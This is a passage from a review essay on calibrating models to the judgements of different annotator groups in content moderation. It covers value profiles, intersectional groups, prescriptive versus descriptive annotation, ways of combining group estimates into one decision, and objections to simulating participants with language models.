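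Groups based on values may each mix people from different demographic groups, as the four DICES clusters did, in which case they reveal little about how demographic groups differ. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) sorted 57 annotators of YouTube comments into two clusters by their moral profiles. The smaller cluster contained 32% of the women and 20% of the men, which the paper treats as an even spread. With so few annotators, this 12-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so the study can't show whether gender and moral profile are related.

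Values can also describe judgements instead of people. Parappan and Henao note that their method doesn't assign anyone a fixed identity, since the same person may reason from care about one text and from autonomy about another. They also tested how much the choice of value groups matters. A model trained on Schwartz's ten values was close to calibrated on the three groups formed from annotators' reasons. When a model was trained on the three groups instead, calibration carried over only to those of the ten values that were common in the data.

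Predicting individuals well takes a record of their past judgements, which raises the question of how much they must reveal. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 Reddit users on whether someone had behaved badly in a conflict. They sorted what the users had written about themselves into demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships. Sampling from all of a user's comments gave better predictions than selecting a varied set of these disclosures. With five comments on similar situations, the model was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% for five random comments. But about 70% of verdicts cleared the person, so always predicting that verdict would be nearly as accurate, and people would be giving up a lot of privacy for a small gain.

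Sorensen and colleagues warn that a value profile is a guess and may expose values people would rather keep private. They suggest letting people write their own profiles. They also argue it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by groups they didn't choose, but they still see a need for demographic data to check for disparities between groups.

A prediction about a group becomes a stereotype when it is treated as a claim about each member. GPT-4's agreement with individual annotators varied almost as much within groups as across the whole pool, so a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds varied attitudes even within the communities that slurs target, where some members have reclaimed the words. A prediction such as "55% of this group objects" allows for that disagreement, unlike "this group objects".

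### People who belong to several groups

A Black woman belongs to at least two groups, and their averages may not add up to the rate for Black women. If m is the overall rate and the d terms are the two group deviations, then

$$\text{rate for Black women} = m + d_{\text{Black}} + d_{\text{women}} + i$$

where i is the part specific to the combination. Suppose that 40% of all annotators object to a comment, and that the deviations are 10 points for Black annotators and 5 for women. Adding them gives 55%. If 65% of Black women actually object, i is 10 points, and only labels from Black women can reveal it.

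Collecting those labels is expensive. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. The recruits covered all 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, with about 21 people in each. Each person rated about 50 images, so each image has about 32 ratings, roughly one per combination. As with POPQUORN, that is too few ratings to show what a group thinks of a particular item. Dividing the same people by four levels of education as well would make 120 combinations with about five people each.

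A study therefore can't cover every combination of groups. It could give priority to the combinations that the texts attack. If some comments attack Black women, for example, checking the model on Black annotators and on women separately is a poor test of its calibration to Black women.

### Recording beliefs or applying one rule

There is also a case for calibrating to no group. A platform has to treat a comment the same way whoever reads it, and users need to know in advance what the platform will remove. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own beliefs, so disagreement is part of the result. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief, set out in written guidelines, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines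 or that the guidelines are inadequate. If a model reproduced each group's labels on a prescriptive task, some of the labels it reproduced would be mistakes.

Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, and gave each group different instructions. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly.

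| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't produce a common standard. A dataset labelled using a short definition probably records personal opinions, even if its builders treat the labels as applications of a rule. The agreement under detailed guidelines shows that people can follow a rule, but they could agree just as much when following a bad one.

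*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guidelines they relied on for each text. If two groups label a text differently, researchers can see whether the groups applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently.

The usual reply is that writing the rule already favours someone's view. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines may disregard the beliefs of people outside the majority if marginalised people don't help write them. Studies comparing experts with other annotators show that it matters who writes the rule. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared safety experts' labels with those of over 100 ordinary raters on 350 chatbot conversations. They argue that who defines safety and who judges it may change the conclusions. Google's experts were stricter than most annotators on DICES-350,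 but *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites an earlier study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did.

Guidelines can also shape what annotators notice. In the image study, the guidelines influenced which images annotators flagged and the moral reasons they gave. Many annotators described fear or disgust that the official categories of harm didn't cover.

Still, a written rule has the advantage that people can read and challenge it. A majority vote also favours one view, but doesn't require anyone to state it. A platform could combine the two kinds of annotation by surveying each group's beliefs about a sample of comments, using the results to help write the rule, and then training a model to apply it. Per-group calibration would matter for the survey, and ordinary accuracy for applying the rule.

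### Prejudiced judgements and attacks on other groups

Suppose a comment insults a small religious group, and 80% of the group's members call it offensive, compared with 10% of everyone else. A calibrated model should predict 10% for everyone else, even if prejudice explains the low figure. Predicting a prejudiced judgement accurately doesn't give anyone a reason to act on that judgement. If developers raised the prediction, a researcher studying prejudice would get the wrong answer, and a platform wouldn't learn that most of its users don't find the insult offensive.

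Prejudice can also make people more likely to take offence, so the group that takes more offence is not always the one that needs protection. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A platform that acted on those ratings would remove more posts by Black users because of their dialect.

One response is to give more weight to ratings from the people a text attacks. Fleisig and colleagues built their model to predict the targeted group's ratings, and Röttger and colleagues mention a dataset in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. But some comments attack several groups at once, and members of a targeted group may disagree, as they do about reclaimed slurs.

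The wording of the question also matters. In the image study, annotators consistently rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves. An insult may offend few people outside the group it targets, even if many of them believe it harms that group. A model calibrated to answers about personal offence would miss that belief.

Someone also has to decide which judgements are prejudiced, and people will disagree about that too. It is better to state this decision as a separate rule than to build it into the estimates. For example, a platform could have a rule that other people's indifference to an insult is not a reason to keep it.

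### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective a user specifies.
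- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Per-group calibration is distributional pluralism with each group as the population. It also requires some steerability, because the model has to predict the judgements of whichever group it is asked about. In the earlier example, 20% of group A and 70% of group B find a comment offensive, and B makes up 15% of annotators. A model that outputs 27.5% for everyone has distributional pluralism for the whole population but can't be steered to B. A model that always answers "offensive" when asked about B can be steered, but its answer leaves out the 30% of B who disagree. Per-group calibration requires the model to answer 70% when asked about B.

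Group estimates don't provide Overton pluralism, because percentages don't explain why people hold each view. But they could improve an Overton answer. Sorensen and colleagues warn that listing every view can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support each has.

A distributionally pluralistic model often expresses a common opinion even if it is harmful, and its random answers are unsuitable where a system must behave predictably. A moderation model that drew its decisions at random from the pooled distribution would remove the same comment 27.5% of the time. An LLM judge can avoid this inconsistency by reporting the percentage and leaving the decision to a fixed rule.

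### Turning group estimates into one decision

Even perfect group estimates don't determine what to do with a comment. If a platform removes comments that at least 50% find offensive, whether it removes a particular comment depends on how it combines the two groups' rates.

| Rule | Combined rate | Decision | Harm ratio at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by population (85% and 15%) | 27.5% | keep | 2.6 |
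| Weight the groups equally | 45% | keep | 1.2 |
| Defer to the more offended group | 70% | remove | 0.4 |

The threshold is a value judgement too. A threshold of 50% makes sense if showing the comment to someone it offends is exactly as bad as withholding it from someone it doesn't. If r is the combined rate and the first harm is c times as bad as the second, removing the comment does less harm when

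$$c\,r > 1 - r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad c > \frac{1-r}{r}$$

The last column of the table gives this value of c. Under population weighting, removal is justified only if causing offence is at least 2.6 times as bad as withholding the comment.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that can give more or less weight to whoever does worst. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the benefits to n people or groups, the overall score is

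$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

When α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α grows, the score approaches the smallest benefit, so the best decision becomes the one that does the most for the worst-off.

Helping the worst-off group can lead to a different decision from deferring to the more offended group. Suppose that everyone who finds the comment offensive wants it removed, that everyone else wants it kept, and that a group's benefit is the share of its members who get their way. Keeping the comment satisfies 80% of A and 30% of B. Removing it satisfies 20% of A and 70% of B. The worst-off group's benefit is 30% if the comment stays and 20% if it is removed, so maximizing that benefit means keeping the comment. Deferring to B means removing it, because the effect on A is ignored.

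Deferring to the most offended group is also the rule most sensitive to noise. Suppose that 40% of each of ten groups would object to a comment, and that 21 members of each group rate it. The highest of the ten observed rates will average about 56%, so the platform will usually remove the comment even though only a minority of each group would object to it. Weighting by population is much less sensitive to noise in small groups, but it lets a large group outvote a small one whenever they disagree.

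If users can set their own filters, a platform can use a separate estimate for each group instead of combining them into one decision for everyone. Filters don't help with a threat or a false accusation, which can harm its target even if the target never sees it.

### Do simulated groups displace real ones?

Someone could accept all of this and still object to using a model's estimate of what a group thinks. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that considered replacing human participants with language models. Ten were in favour, five were mixed and one was critical. The reasons for replacing participants included speed (mentioned in 14), lower costs (8), more diverse data (8) and protecting people from harm (6).

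Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with models conflicts with the purposes of participation, and that better models wouldn't fix this. Real participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain or resist, and they can report unethical conduct to a regulator or the press. When developers simulate a group, they keep those powers for themselves. Researchers also have less basis for interpreting the answers, because they can imagine themselves in another person's position far more credibly than in a model's. In the example, a model might correctly predict that 70% of B would object to the comment, but nobody would have asked B whether 50% is the right threshold or whether "offensive" is the right question.

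The reply is that models can extend scarce human labels without replacing the people who give them. *From Fallback to Frontline* found that one model estimate can be worth several human labels. It recommends using models for routine estimates, checking them regularly against people, and saving human effort for cases that need context or legitimacy. It also accepts that direct participation may matter more than accuracy when the stakes are high. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly argues that models can complement human participants but can't replace them.

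This reply is weakest for small and narrowly defined groups, where extra labels would be most useful but the models' errors were generally larger. Attitudes also change after a model's training ends, so checking old estimates requires new human labels.

However, ordinary annotation gives people little of the power that Agnew and colleagues want them to have. Annotators paid to answer fixed questions about Reddit comments can refuse the work, but they don't choose the questions or decide how the results are used. The objection therefore applies more strongly to replacing consultation with a model than to using a model to label another 10,000 comments. Agnew and colleagues suggest that participants help set a project's goals and then monitor whether their simulated substitutes represent them. For a moderation system, members of each affected group could help choose the groups, the wording of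 the question and the removal threshold, and could contest the model's estimates.
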